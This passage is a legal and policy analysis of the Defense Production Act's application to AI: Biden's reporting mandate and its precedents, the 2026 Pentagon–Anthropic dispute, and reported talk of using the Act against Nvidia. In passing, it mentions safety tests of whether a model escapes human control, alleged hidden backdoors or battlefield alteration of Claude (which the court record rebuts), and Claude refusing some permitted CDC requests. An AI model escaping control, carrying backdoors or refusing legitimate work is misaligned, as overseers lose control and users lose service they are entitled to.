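Burchett asked the Oversight witnesses whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he was not aware of any such use. Chilson mentioned the request to AI companies and said he knew of no earlier case.

In fact there were many precedents, as another subcommittee had heard nine days earlier, on March 12, at a hearing on renewing the Act. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri chaired that hearing, which is recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Mission Critical* (2024). Representative Young Kim of California observed that the order used a power to compel information from an industry where the government had not otherwise used Title I or Title III, and she asked whether that had happened before. Nicastro answered that Commerce had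 historically used Title VII for its industrial base assessments, though to his knowledge never for AI. He gave no opinion on whether the order was lawful, but said it raised the question of where Congress thought the power should apply.

Commerce had also used the power to ask about problems that had little to do with production capacity. In January 2010 it published an assessment of counterfeit electronics, based on a survey of 387 companies and organizations about the fake parts they had come across. The following year the Obama administration used section 705 to get information from telecommunications companies about their networks, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Commerce asked for a detailed account of the foreign-made hardware and software in those networks, amid growing concern about Chinese espionage.

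The telecommunications survey is a better precedent for AI reporting than anything the witnesses mentioned. Officials wanted to know whether a product the country relied on was secure, which is close to asking how well an AI developer protects its model. But the survey did not go as far as the 2023 order, because the government asked what was in the networks and did not ask the companies to report how much damage their services could do if misused.

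Later in the Oversight hearing, Chilson put his objection more carefully, saying the government had never used the Act for a regulatory purpose, to make a technology safer or more limited. That is much easier to defend than the claim that the government had never used the Act to collect information.

Other witnesses at the March 12 hearing disagreed about how widely the Act should apply. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argued that it had always covered the civilian economy too, because "we do not have two economies." Roger Zakheim of the Ronald Reagan Institute wanted Congress to restore the 1950 definition of national defense. Jeffrey Nadaner, who had helped run the Act's programs at the Pentagon, complained of "promiscuous growth" in the definition. Zakheim and Nadaner were talking mainly about how the government spent Title III money, but their proposals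 support the argument that the Act can cover AI safety reporting, because they imply that the current definition is broad.

Nadaner also thought mandatory surveys were outdated, because officials could buy commercial data on supply chains and get answers almost instantly. That may be true of chips and servers, whose shipments and contracts leave records, but no data company could have sold Commerce the results of confidential tests on an unreleased model.

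Luetkemeyer entered into the record a letter from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns for smaller government. *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024) argues that the Act "lacks checks and balances and transparency requirements." The criticism about transparency is fair, because companies' answers are confidential and people outside the government can't easily tell whether a survey produced a real study.

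### What the chip surveys show

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, questioned Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she responded by citing other uses of the Act, including for semiconductors. The foundation thought she was avoiding the question. But a close enough precedent would be a good answer, and Commerce's chip surveys were the closest precedent from her tenure.

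The earliest request was voluntary in form. In September 2021, with carmakers idling factories for lack of chips, the Commerce Department asked chip manufacturers and their customers to answer questions by November 8 about inventories, order backlogs, delivery times and each manufacturer's largest customers for each product. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had ways to require the data if companies did not volunteer it, and officials indicated they were considering using the Defense Production Act. Some of the largest manufacturers were Taiwanese or South Korean and worried about exposing their customers' secrets, but most gave at least partial answers.

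Commerce received more than 150 responses. In January 2022 it reported that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. A buyer with so little in reserve might have to stop production if a single factory overseas closed for two weeks.

Tucker told the Financial Services subcommittee that Presidents Trump and Biden had both used the possibility of mandatory requests under Title VII to get more voluntary agreements from industry. For example, Commerce never followed its 2021 request with an order, so companies had nothing to challenge, and the government got most of what it wanted without defending its reading of section 705. However, companies that are pressured but not ordered to respond can leave out whatever they consider most sensitive.

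In January 2024, the same month as the AI survey, Commerce began a mandatory survey on mature chips, older designs used in cars, medical devices and weapons. Commerce asked American companies where they got these chips and how much they depended on Chinese manufacturers. That December, Raimondo said that two-thirds of American products that use chips contained Chinese-made mature chips, and that half of the companies did not know where their chips came from. The Biden administration then opened a trade investigation into China's chip industry under a different law.

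This helps the defenders of AI reporting in one respect. Commerce used section 705 to learn about a security risk, and the government then used a law unrelated to the Defense Production Act to act on the findings. Nobody seriously argued that this made the survey unlawful. So the fact that AI reports might inform later regulation does not by itself take them outside section 705, as Mehra suggests in her brief for the Mercatus Center.

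The chip surveys, however, were mainly about supply. Commerce wanted to know who made the chips, who bought them and what would happen if deliveries stopped. It did not need to ask whether someone could use a chip to build a weapon. Congress had also told Commerce, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, to use section 705 to study the microelectronics industry. Nicastro cites that law as an example of Congress directing how officials use the Defense Production Act. No statute gave a similar instruction for AI. The president could start a study without one, but he would have been in a much stronger position with it.

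### The National Taxpayers Union and Mercatus critiques

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argued that AI had little to do with national defense. NTU's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls AI's link to defense "incredibly limited" compared with that of missile parts, ventilators or even baby formula. As evidence that the feared dangers were remote, it cites a $5 million prize, still unclaimed at the time, for an AI model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a feat NTU considered far short of designing weapons of mass destruction.

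Later events have weakened that argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon considered one company's AI important enough to threaten to use the Act to secure it. Skill at mathematics does not prove that a model can help build a weapon, but NTU had cited the lack of that skill as a reason for doubt. Officials also carry out studies because they do not yet know the answer, so waiting for proof would defeat the purpose.

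NTU's other main charge was that the reporting duty amounted to "backdoor licensing," but section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission. NTU had a stronger argument that the precedent might discourage investment. If a president can use a loose connection to national defense to impose conditions on AI, a company planning an expensive chip factory has to consider what a later president might do to it. The Act's power to direct supply creates more of this risk than its power to require information.

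Mehra accepts that AI matters to national defense but objects that the reports did not serve it. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against government contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had based the order on a broadly worded procurement law. Mehra reads the case to require a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it, so a president cannot justify an order merely by showing it might do some good.

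A court might well apply a test like that to AI reporting, though *Reich* supports this less directly than it seems to, because the judges struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law. Mehra also understates the nexus. She lists fraud, bias, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content among the aims of the reporting duty, but those come from the opening sections of a long order that covered all of them. Section 4.2, which contained the reporting duty, was much narrower.

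She is more persuasive when she says that AI was not in short supply and that the reports looked designed to inform future rules. But she concedes that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 already covered how companies protected their models, so her complaint on that subject is largely about how Biden justified the reporting.

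One of Mehra's proposals would go further than Biden did. She suggests that a president could lawfully require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter enemy cyberattacks. Section 705 lets the government ask what a company has done but not tell it how to train a model, and Mehra does not identify another section that would allow such an order.

### Which reports would help measure industrial capacity?

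Companies had to report several different things, so the dispute is easier to judge one item at a time. The table rates how useful each item would be for finding out whether American industry can supply AI for national defense, and for finding out whether a model is safe.

| What companies had to report | Use in judging industrial capacity | Use in judging safety |
|---|---|---|
| Location and computing power of large clusters | High | Low |
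| Current and planned training of large models | High | Low |
| Who owns and holds the model weights | Moderate | Moderate |
| Protection of training and weights from attackers | Moderate | High |
| Tests of whether a model escapes human control | Moderate, if the military might use the model | High |
| Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons | Low | High |
| Steps taken to make a model safer | Low to moderate | High |

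Commerce could easily defend the reports on clusters and training. If the Pentagon needed a very large model trained within six months, officials would want to know which companies had enough chips in one place and whether those chips were already committed. Commerce asked the same questions about chip inventories and backlogs in 2021. Plans for future training matter too, since a study without them would miss capacity that companies were about to use.

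The middle rows depend on how one reads "capabilities." An industry that loses its best models to foreign spies is less able to support the national defense, and the telecommunications survey suggests that Commerce can ask about such weaknesses. The military also cannot rely on a model that does not follow its operators' instructions, so testing for that is partly testing whether the product works. A company that had never sold to the military and did not intend to could object, but industrial base studies cover what an industry could supply as well as what it already supplies.

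Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are the hardest to fit under section 705. Commerce said the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who used such models. The government has good reason to want this information, and the Act's definition of national defense is broad enough to cover that purpose. But the study must still be about what American industry can do to support national defense, and a finding that a model would help a terrorist is mostly about the threat. Commerce could reply that vaccine makers need to know what to prepare for, but it would then have to explain why it needed the results from every large developer each quarter.

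The repeated reporting is less of a problem than critics suggested. Section 705 lets the president require "reports and the keeping of such records," which suggests that Congress expected some duties to continue over time. A single survey of an industry that changes as fast as AI would soon be out of date. Commerce's proposed catch-all question about national security concerns is harder to defend, because the Act requires officials to define an inquiry's scope before it starts.

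A court could therefore have upheld the reporting requirements for clusters and training while striking down some of those for safety. It might also have upheld all of them, because section 705 gives the president so much discretion. A company that wanted to challenge the requirements would have done best to answer the questions about chips and refuse the ones about weapons tests, so that the judge had to consider the government's weakest argument separately.

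### No ruling, and little interest after 2024

No court decided the question, and no company is known to have sued over the survey or refused to answer it. Mehra's January 2025 brief discussed judicial review only as a possibility. Trump revoked Biden's order that month, before Commerce had finished its rule, so developers had no continuing duty to challenge.

Congress also moved on from the dispute. Luetkemeyer's subcommittee held a second hearing on May 8, 2024, at which Thea Kendler testified for the Commerce Department (2024), four months before she signed the proposed rule. By the time the subcommittee took up renewal again on June 12, 2025, the AI reporting duty no longer existed. Levin's written testimony for that hearing, "Evaluating the Defense Production Act," covers industrial base assessments without mentioning AI. It quotes Commerce's own description of their purpose: to follow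 trends, compare companies' performance and "raise awareness of diminishing manufacturing capabilities." A critic of the AI survey could cite that last purpose against it, since American AI was not widely thought to be diminishing.

The House record of the June hearing includes a draft bill to modernize and renew the Act. A field hearing in Ohio that August focused on critical minerals (Picon 2025, *Minerals a focus in hearing on Defense Production Act*). Congress appears to have held no hearing in 2026 on whether section 705 covers AI safety reports. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, one of that year's renewal bills would let more officials collect information under the Act.

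## Threats to use the Act against Anthropic and Nvidia in 2026

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. The Pentagon already had Claude and had no complaint about slow delivery, but it wanted to use the model without two restrictions in Anthropic's terms. In November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to help Nvidia's chief executive get his job back, which the Pentagon denied. Neither episode led to an order, so arguments about what the Act would have allowed still rest on its text and the Commerce Department's regulations.

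### The terms in dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

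In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to add it, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), which Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the day after Hegseth made his threat.

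Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address." He said the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

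Hegseth answered that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage terms. Still, a commander who might need an exception during a battle has good reason to dislike having to call the company for one. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, mostly criticize the government but accept that a vendor able to restrict uses during operations creates "a single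 point of failure."

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Hegseth said he might instead invoke the Act to designate Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

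The Act contains no procedure for designating a company as essential. Its compulsory powers apply to contracts, materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Invoking it would have been a far more coercive use of the Act than President Biden's reporting requirement.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. By March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein had concluded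 that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act.

The administration had still not ruled out compelling Anthropic. Trump warned that if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply." Hegseth announced that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither cited a law. The existing agreement may have required Anthropic to continue for a while, and after that the Act would have been the obvious statute to try. The government never had to test whether it could compel the company, because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

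Hegseth's formal letter, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the designation as the first of its kind against an American company. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

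Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, both separate from the Defense Production Act. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic filed a separate case over each on March 9 and described the two laws as separate legal authorities in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

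| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: temporarily blocked the designation | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, 2–1 |
| Further review | Appeal from the March ruling reached the Ninth Circuit on April 2 | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

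Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its authority under section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling or altering Claude during combat. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

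The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

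The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, even though Anthropic won in California. The ban is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

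Anthropic argues in its October petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American businesses could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the two courts' conflicting conclusions do give the judges a reason to reconsider the ruling.

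All of this litigation is about the power Hegseth used after he dropped the threat. To judge the threat itself, it helps to separate three things the Pentagon might have ordered Anthropic to do.

### Faster delivery of the same product

Section 101(a) clearly covers an order for faster delivery. Rozenshtein calls the priority power the Act's "workhorse" and notes that agencies already use it for software and IT services. Anthropic sells Claude, so it could not refuse a rated order by arguing that it does not supply the product.

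The power would not have been very useful against Anthropic, though. The company can give the Pentagon another copy of a model without taking it from anyone else. The scarce resource is the computing capacity needed to run the model. The Pentagon gets Claude through partner companies' platforms, so a rated order for more capacity would often have bound a cloud company instead.

A rated order would also have left Anthropic's usage rules in place if they count as terms of sale, because a supplier may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." The Pentagon could then have had Claude sooner, but still under the restrictions it was trying to avoid.

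### The same model without the usage terms

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon was most likely to demand the existing model without the contractual restrictions. He expected the government to argue that this was the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, and that only the contract would change.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports that argument. In the California case, the company showed that the Pentagon's usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon uses the model. Those facts helped the company rebut the charge that it could sabotage Claude remotely. In a case about the Act, a government lawyer would cite them to show that deleting two clauses does not change the software.

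Anthropic would probably reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. It told Lin's court that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." That explains why the company cares about the restrictions, but it does not establish that they are part of the product. Anthropic has a better argument in its usage policy, which describes the prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready." A company that sells a crane rated for ten tons is not selling a twenty-ton crane, even if the buyer can overload it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a crane maker usually just disclaims responsibility for overloading, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid the prohibited uses.

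The government could argue that "regularly established terms of sale or payment" means matters like price, delivery and credit rather than limits on use. But software companies sell their products largely through licenses that say what customers may do with them, so it would be odd to exclude the most important part of the license. The government has a better argument that Anthropic's terms may vary too much from customer to customer to be "regularly" established. Anthropic had written special terms for the Pentagon, agreed to drop most of its restrictions and, by Michael's account, discussed exceptions to the rest. Anthropic could answer that the two disputed restrictions had been in its Pentagon terms from the beginning.

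Section 707 bars companies from giving rated orders worse terms than other orders, but that would not help the Pentagon much either, which already had looser terms than commercial customers.

The Commerce Department could override the regulation by directing Anthropic to accept the order, leaving only the statute in dispute. Rozenshtein thinks the government's best answer is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. An order could give the Pentagon access to Claude on condition that Anthropic's restrictions did not apply. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk," but adds that the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

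Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so his view that the Act's wording leans toward the Pentagon is hard to dismiss as partisan. But he may give the allocation language too much weight. To allocate something is to decide who gets how much of it, and the Pentagon already had the model. If the president could attach any condition to any allocation, he could also set prices, which section 104 forbids unless Congress approves. The government could respond that section 104 shows Congress knew how to rule out particular conditions and did not rule out this one.

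The Commerce Department's regulations are a bigger obstacle. They allow allocation only for shortages that rated orders cannot relieve without severe disruption. Hegseth had told Anthropic directly that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Endrias and Rozenshtein report that OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the day after Hegseth's announcement. A president could change the regulations or set them aside, but the government would have difficulty showing a shortage under the existing ones.

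Even if the Pentagon had won this argument, it might not have got everything it wanted, because a model's training can make it refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Without Anthropic's help, deleting a contract clause would not make Claude perform a task it refused.

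### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to justify, because the Pentagon would be ordering a model that did not yet exist. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it in operations.

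The priority power would not help the government get a version of Claude with the safeguards removed, because there is no existing product to deliver sooner. The government would have to rely on the power to require "acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone the president finds capable. Anthropic is capable of training models, but the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not supply that version of Claude.

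Jamie Baker, who made the early case for using the Act to secure computing power, found that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency read it broadly, as letting the government compel a company to make something new. Baker himself thought that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Rozenshtein, who recounts Baker's analysis, agrees that the text is unclear and adds that the major questions doctrine would make judges more reluctant to find such a large power in ambiguous words.

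The government does have a textual argument, because the Act counts developing a critical technology item as a service. Rozenshtein expects the government would describe retraining in those terms. But this would show only that the Act covers this kind of work, and Anthropic could still say that retraining is a service it does not perform.

The government has a stronger argument based on Claude Gov, the models Anthropic already produces specifically for national security customers. If the service is "adapting Claude for the government," Anthropic already performs it, and a new version is another job of the same kind. But a court could also describe the service as "removing Claude's safeguards," which Anthropic has never done. The regulation offers little guidance on how specifically to describe the work. The government's natural precedent would be General Motors' ventilators, but GM had already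 chosen to make them when Trump signed his order.

The government could order Anthropic to retrain a model, but the employment exception means it could not stop the company's engineers from resigning. A car factory could replace some reluctant workers fairly quickly, but training a frontier model depends on a smaller number of specialists. Those who joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety might be the first to leave.

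It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had complied. The government can check an order for ventilators by counting them, but an order for a model without safeguards would have to specify which requests the model must answer, how reliably, and how much the retraining could reduce its other abilities. If Anthropic delivered a model that answered 95 percent of the military's test questions and refused the rest, the Pentagon might suspect that the company had not tried. To punish it under the Act, prosecutors would have to prove that it had willfully failed to perform. A judge who ordered compliance might have to supervise the retraining.

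Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out powers they already have. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to give courts the authority to grant it. Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon's position would be stronger than the FBI's was because the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion. He still doubts that courts would readily make a company build something at odds with its own product, and he notes that Anthropic could also bring an untested free-speech claim.

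Rozenshtein, following Bullock, thought that if Hegseth had issued any such order, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and asked a court for a temporary restraining order, because defying the Act is a crime. This would work reasonably well for an order changing the usage terms, since a court could restore them later. It would work less well for an order to retrain the model, because a later ruling in Anthropic's favor could not easily undo the delivery of a model without safeguards.

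### Can a supplier be both essential and a risk?

Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because it was so important to the government and to exclude Claude as too dangerous to use. The two threats seemed to contradict each other. Lin considered the first evidence that the Pentagon did not really believe Claude was too dangerous to use. Endrias and Rozenshtein likewise argued that the government could not credibly call exclusion necessary a few days after treating the technology as indispensable.

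Both could logically be true. A military that depends on one company for a vital component has more reason to worry about that company's reliability, because a failure would do more damage. Hegseth also presented the two threats as alternatives, and a buyer may reasonably say that it will either secure a supplier's cooperation or stop relying on it. The Pentagon could also argue that its opinion had changed, since Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown during the negotiations from something "potentially manageable" into "an unacceptable national security threat."

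The two measures are much harder to reconcile if the fear was sabotage. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" whose model might contain hidden biases, yet using the Act would have kept its software in military systems against the company's will. An order to retrain Claude would have made even less sense, since it would have required a suspected saboteur to build a new model for the armed forces. Someone who feared hidden flaws would want Anthropic's software removed as quickly as possible. The threat makes more sense as a response to Anthropic's open refusal to allow certain uses.

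A buyer can usually respond to a supplier's open refusal by not buying. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could do this if a model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon's other actions suggest that it did not think the danger was immediate. It allowed itself six months to stop using Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes in Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump's announcement. In April, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

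The D.C. Circuit's majority nevertheless found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, so this inconsistency did not decide the case there. It could matter more if the government ever tried to use the Act against Anthropic. To place a rated order, an official would have to say that Claude was necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and the company's lawyers could dispute that by quoting the president's statement that the country did not need it.

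### The report about Nvidia

Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned on November 12, 2026, and admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Early allegations concerned an affair with a former executive of a Singapore company. American officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board at first insisted that it was not considering bringing Huang back, but it reinstated him on November 23. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) reports that Trump said he had been in touch with the directors and "convinced them."

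Later that week the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed whether threatening to use the Act could pressure the board. Michael, who had handled the negotiations with Anthropic, reportedly took part. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could use the law to make Nvidia devote more of its output to military work, at the expense of its profits.

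A Pentagon official told Cook that the conversations "never happened" and that "No such proposal was made by the Secretary, Deputy Secretary, or Under Secretary." This contradicts the Post's sources, who are also anonymous, and the public evidence does not show which account is right. Even the Post's account, as relayed by Cook and The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, describes a discussion among officials and does not establish that anyone made the threat to Nvidia's directors.

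The Jerusalem Post notes that nothing in the Act would have let the government choose Nvidia's chief executive. Title I is an especially poor fit because its priority power excludes employment contracts. Some in the administration worried that losing Huang would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. Even if that concern brought his job within a broad idea of national defense, it would not give the government a power that the statute leaves out.

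The government could lawfully have placed a rated order for chips if the Pentagon needed them for an approved program, but such an order would be less damaging than the unnamed official implied. The Pentagon would have to pay for the chips on terms comparable to other customers', so an order big enough to hurt Nvidia would also need a very large budget. The main harm to Nvidia would be angering the customers whose chips went to the Pentagon instead. If the Pentagon wanted custom military products, Nvidia could object that it did not supply them. That objection would be weaker for a small change to an existing chip than for a new one.

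An allocation order could do more harm because it can redirect a company's output without the government buying anything, but it requires a real supply problem and a written plan. If officials wrote such a plan mainly to influence a board vote, they would have to give a false reason. Endrias and Rozenshtein note, in discussing Anthropic, that the Supreme Court has rejected government actions whose official explanation was contrived.

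### Threats that left nothing to review

Hegseth's threat to Anthropic was explicit, came with a deadline and concerned a product that the Pentagon already used. The company refused, and he turned to another law. The reported discussions about Nvidia concerned something the Act plainly could not require, and Huang returned without any order. Trump spoke to Nvidia's board himself, and Vice President JD Vance helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat. Either could explain the board's decision without the Act, so the two cases do not show that the Act worked against Nvidia but failed against Anthropic.

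Baker had described this kind of pressure in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." Uncertainty about the Act makes the threat more useful, because a company has to consider what it could lose in court as well as its chance of winning. When its legal position is weaker, the government gains more by resolving the dispute before it has to issue an order.

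A company that gives in to informal pressure may also have less protection from liability than it expects. In *Eastern Air Lines*, the manufacturer could use such pressure as a defense because officials had asked for priority deliveries, which the Act covers. If Anthropic had dropped its usage terms or Nvidia's board had rehired Huang to avoid an order, the company would have conceded something the Act may not cover. Section 707's liability shield would be hard to apply to a decision about a chief executive.

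A threat to use the Act can hurt the government in court even if it is never carried out. Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, and the company could not have brought a challenge based on his threat alone. But after the Pentagon took a step that Anthropic could challenge, Lin cited the threat in ruling against Hegseth because it undercut his later claim that the company was dangerous.

Members of Congress have shown more interest in Huang's return than in the possible use of the Act to secure it. Nvidia's board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" before deciding that he posed no security risk. Cook reports that John Curtis, a Republican senator, asked which officials had given that input, and that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded that the administration explain it. Pete Ricketts, another Republican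 senator, said Nvidia still had to answer for missing chips. The senators focused on espionage and smuggling, although Warren's committee is responsible for the Act.

Rozenshtein pointed out in February that Republicans had called even Biden's reporting requirement "overreach," while Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive. He blamed the dispute with Anthropic mainly on Congress, which had never set rules for autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. If it had, he argued, Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would not have needed the Act. That may be too optimistic, since Anthropic also doubted that its model was reliable enough for some of these uses, and a statute would not make it more reliable.

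## Rules that put domestic buyers of AI chips first, and Europe's crisis orders

The United States can put its own buyers first without the Defense Production Act by using export law. A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China needs a license from the Commerce Department, and the government can make the license depend on how the company treats its American customers. The company can avoid filling American orders first by giving up the Chinese sale, so the condition does not force it to sell to anyone. Congress debated such a condition in 2025 and dropped it, but the Commerce Department adopted its own version in January 2026.

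The European Union has a priority power for chip shortages that looks more like the American one. The Dutch government went further in 2025 and used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at a chipmaker.

### The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, in the House as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) opens with his reason, which is that American policy should put Americans, including "small businesses, startups, and universities," in the best position to innovate with AI.

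Moolenaar also drafted a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to refuse any license to export a covered chip to a "country of concern" unless the applicant certified that it had given American buyers a "right of first refusal." The countries include China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes. A right of first refusal normally lets someone match an outside offer, but the bill uses the term much more broadly. The exporter would have to certify that it:

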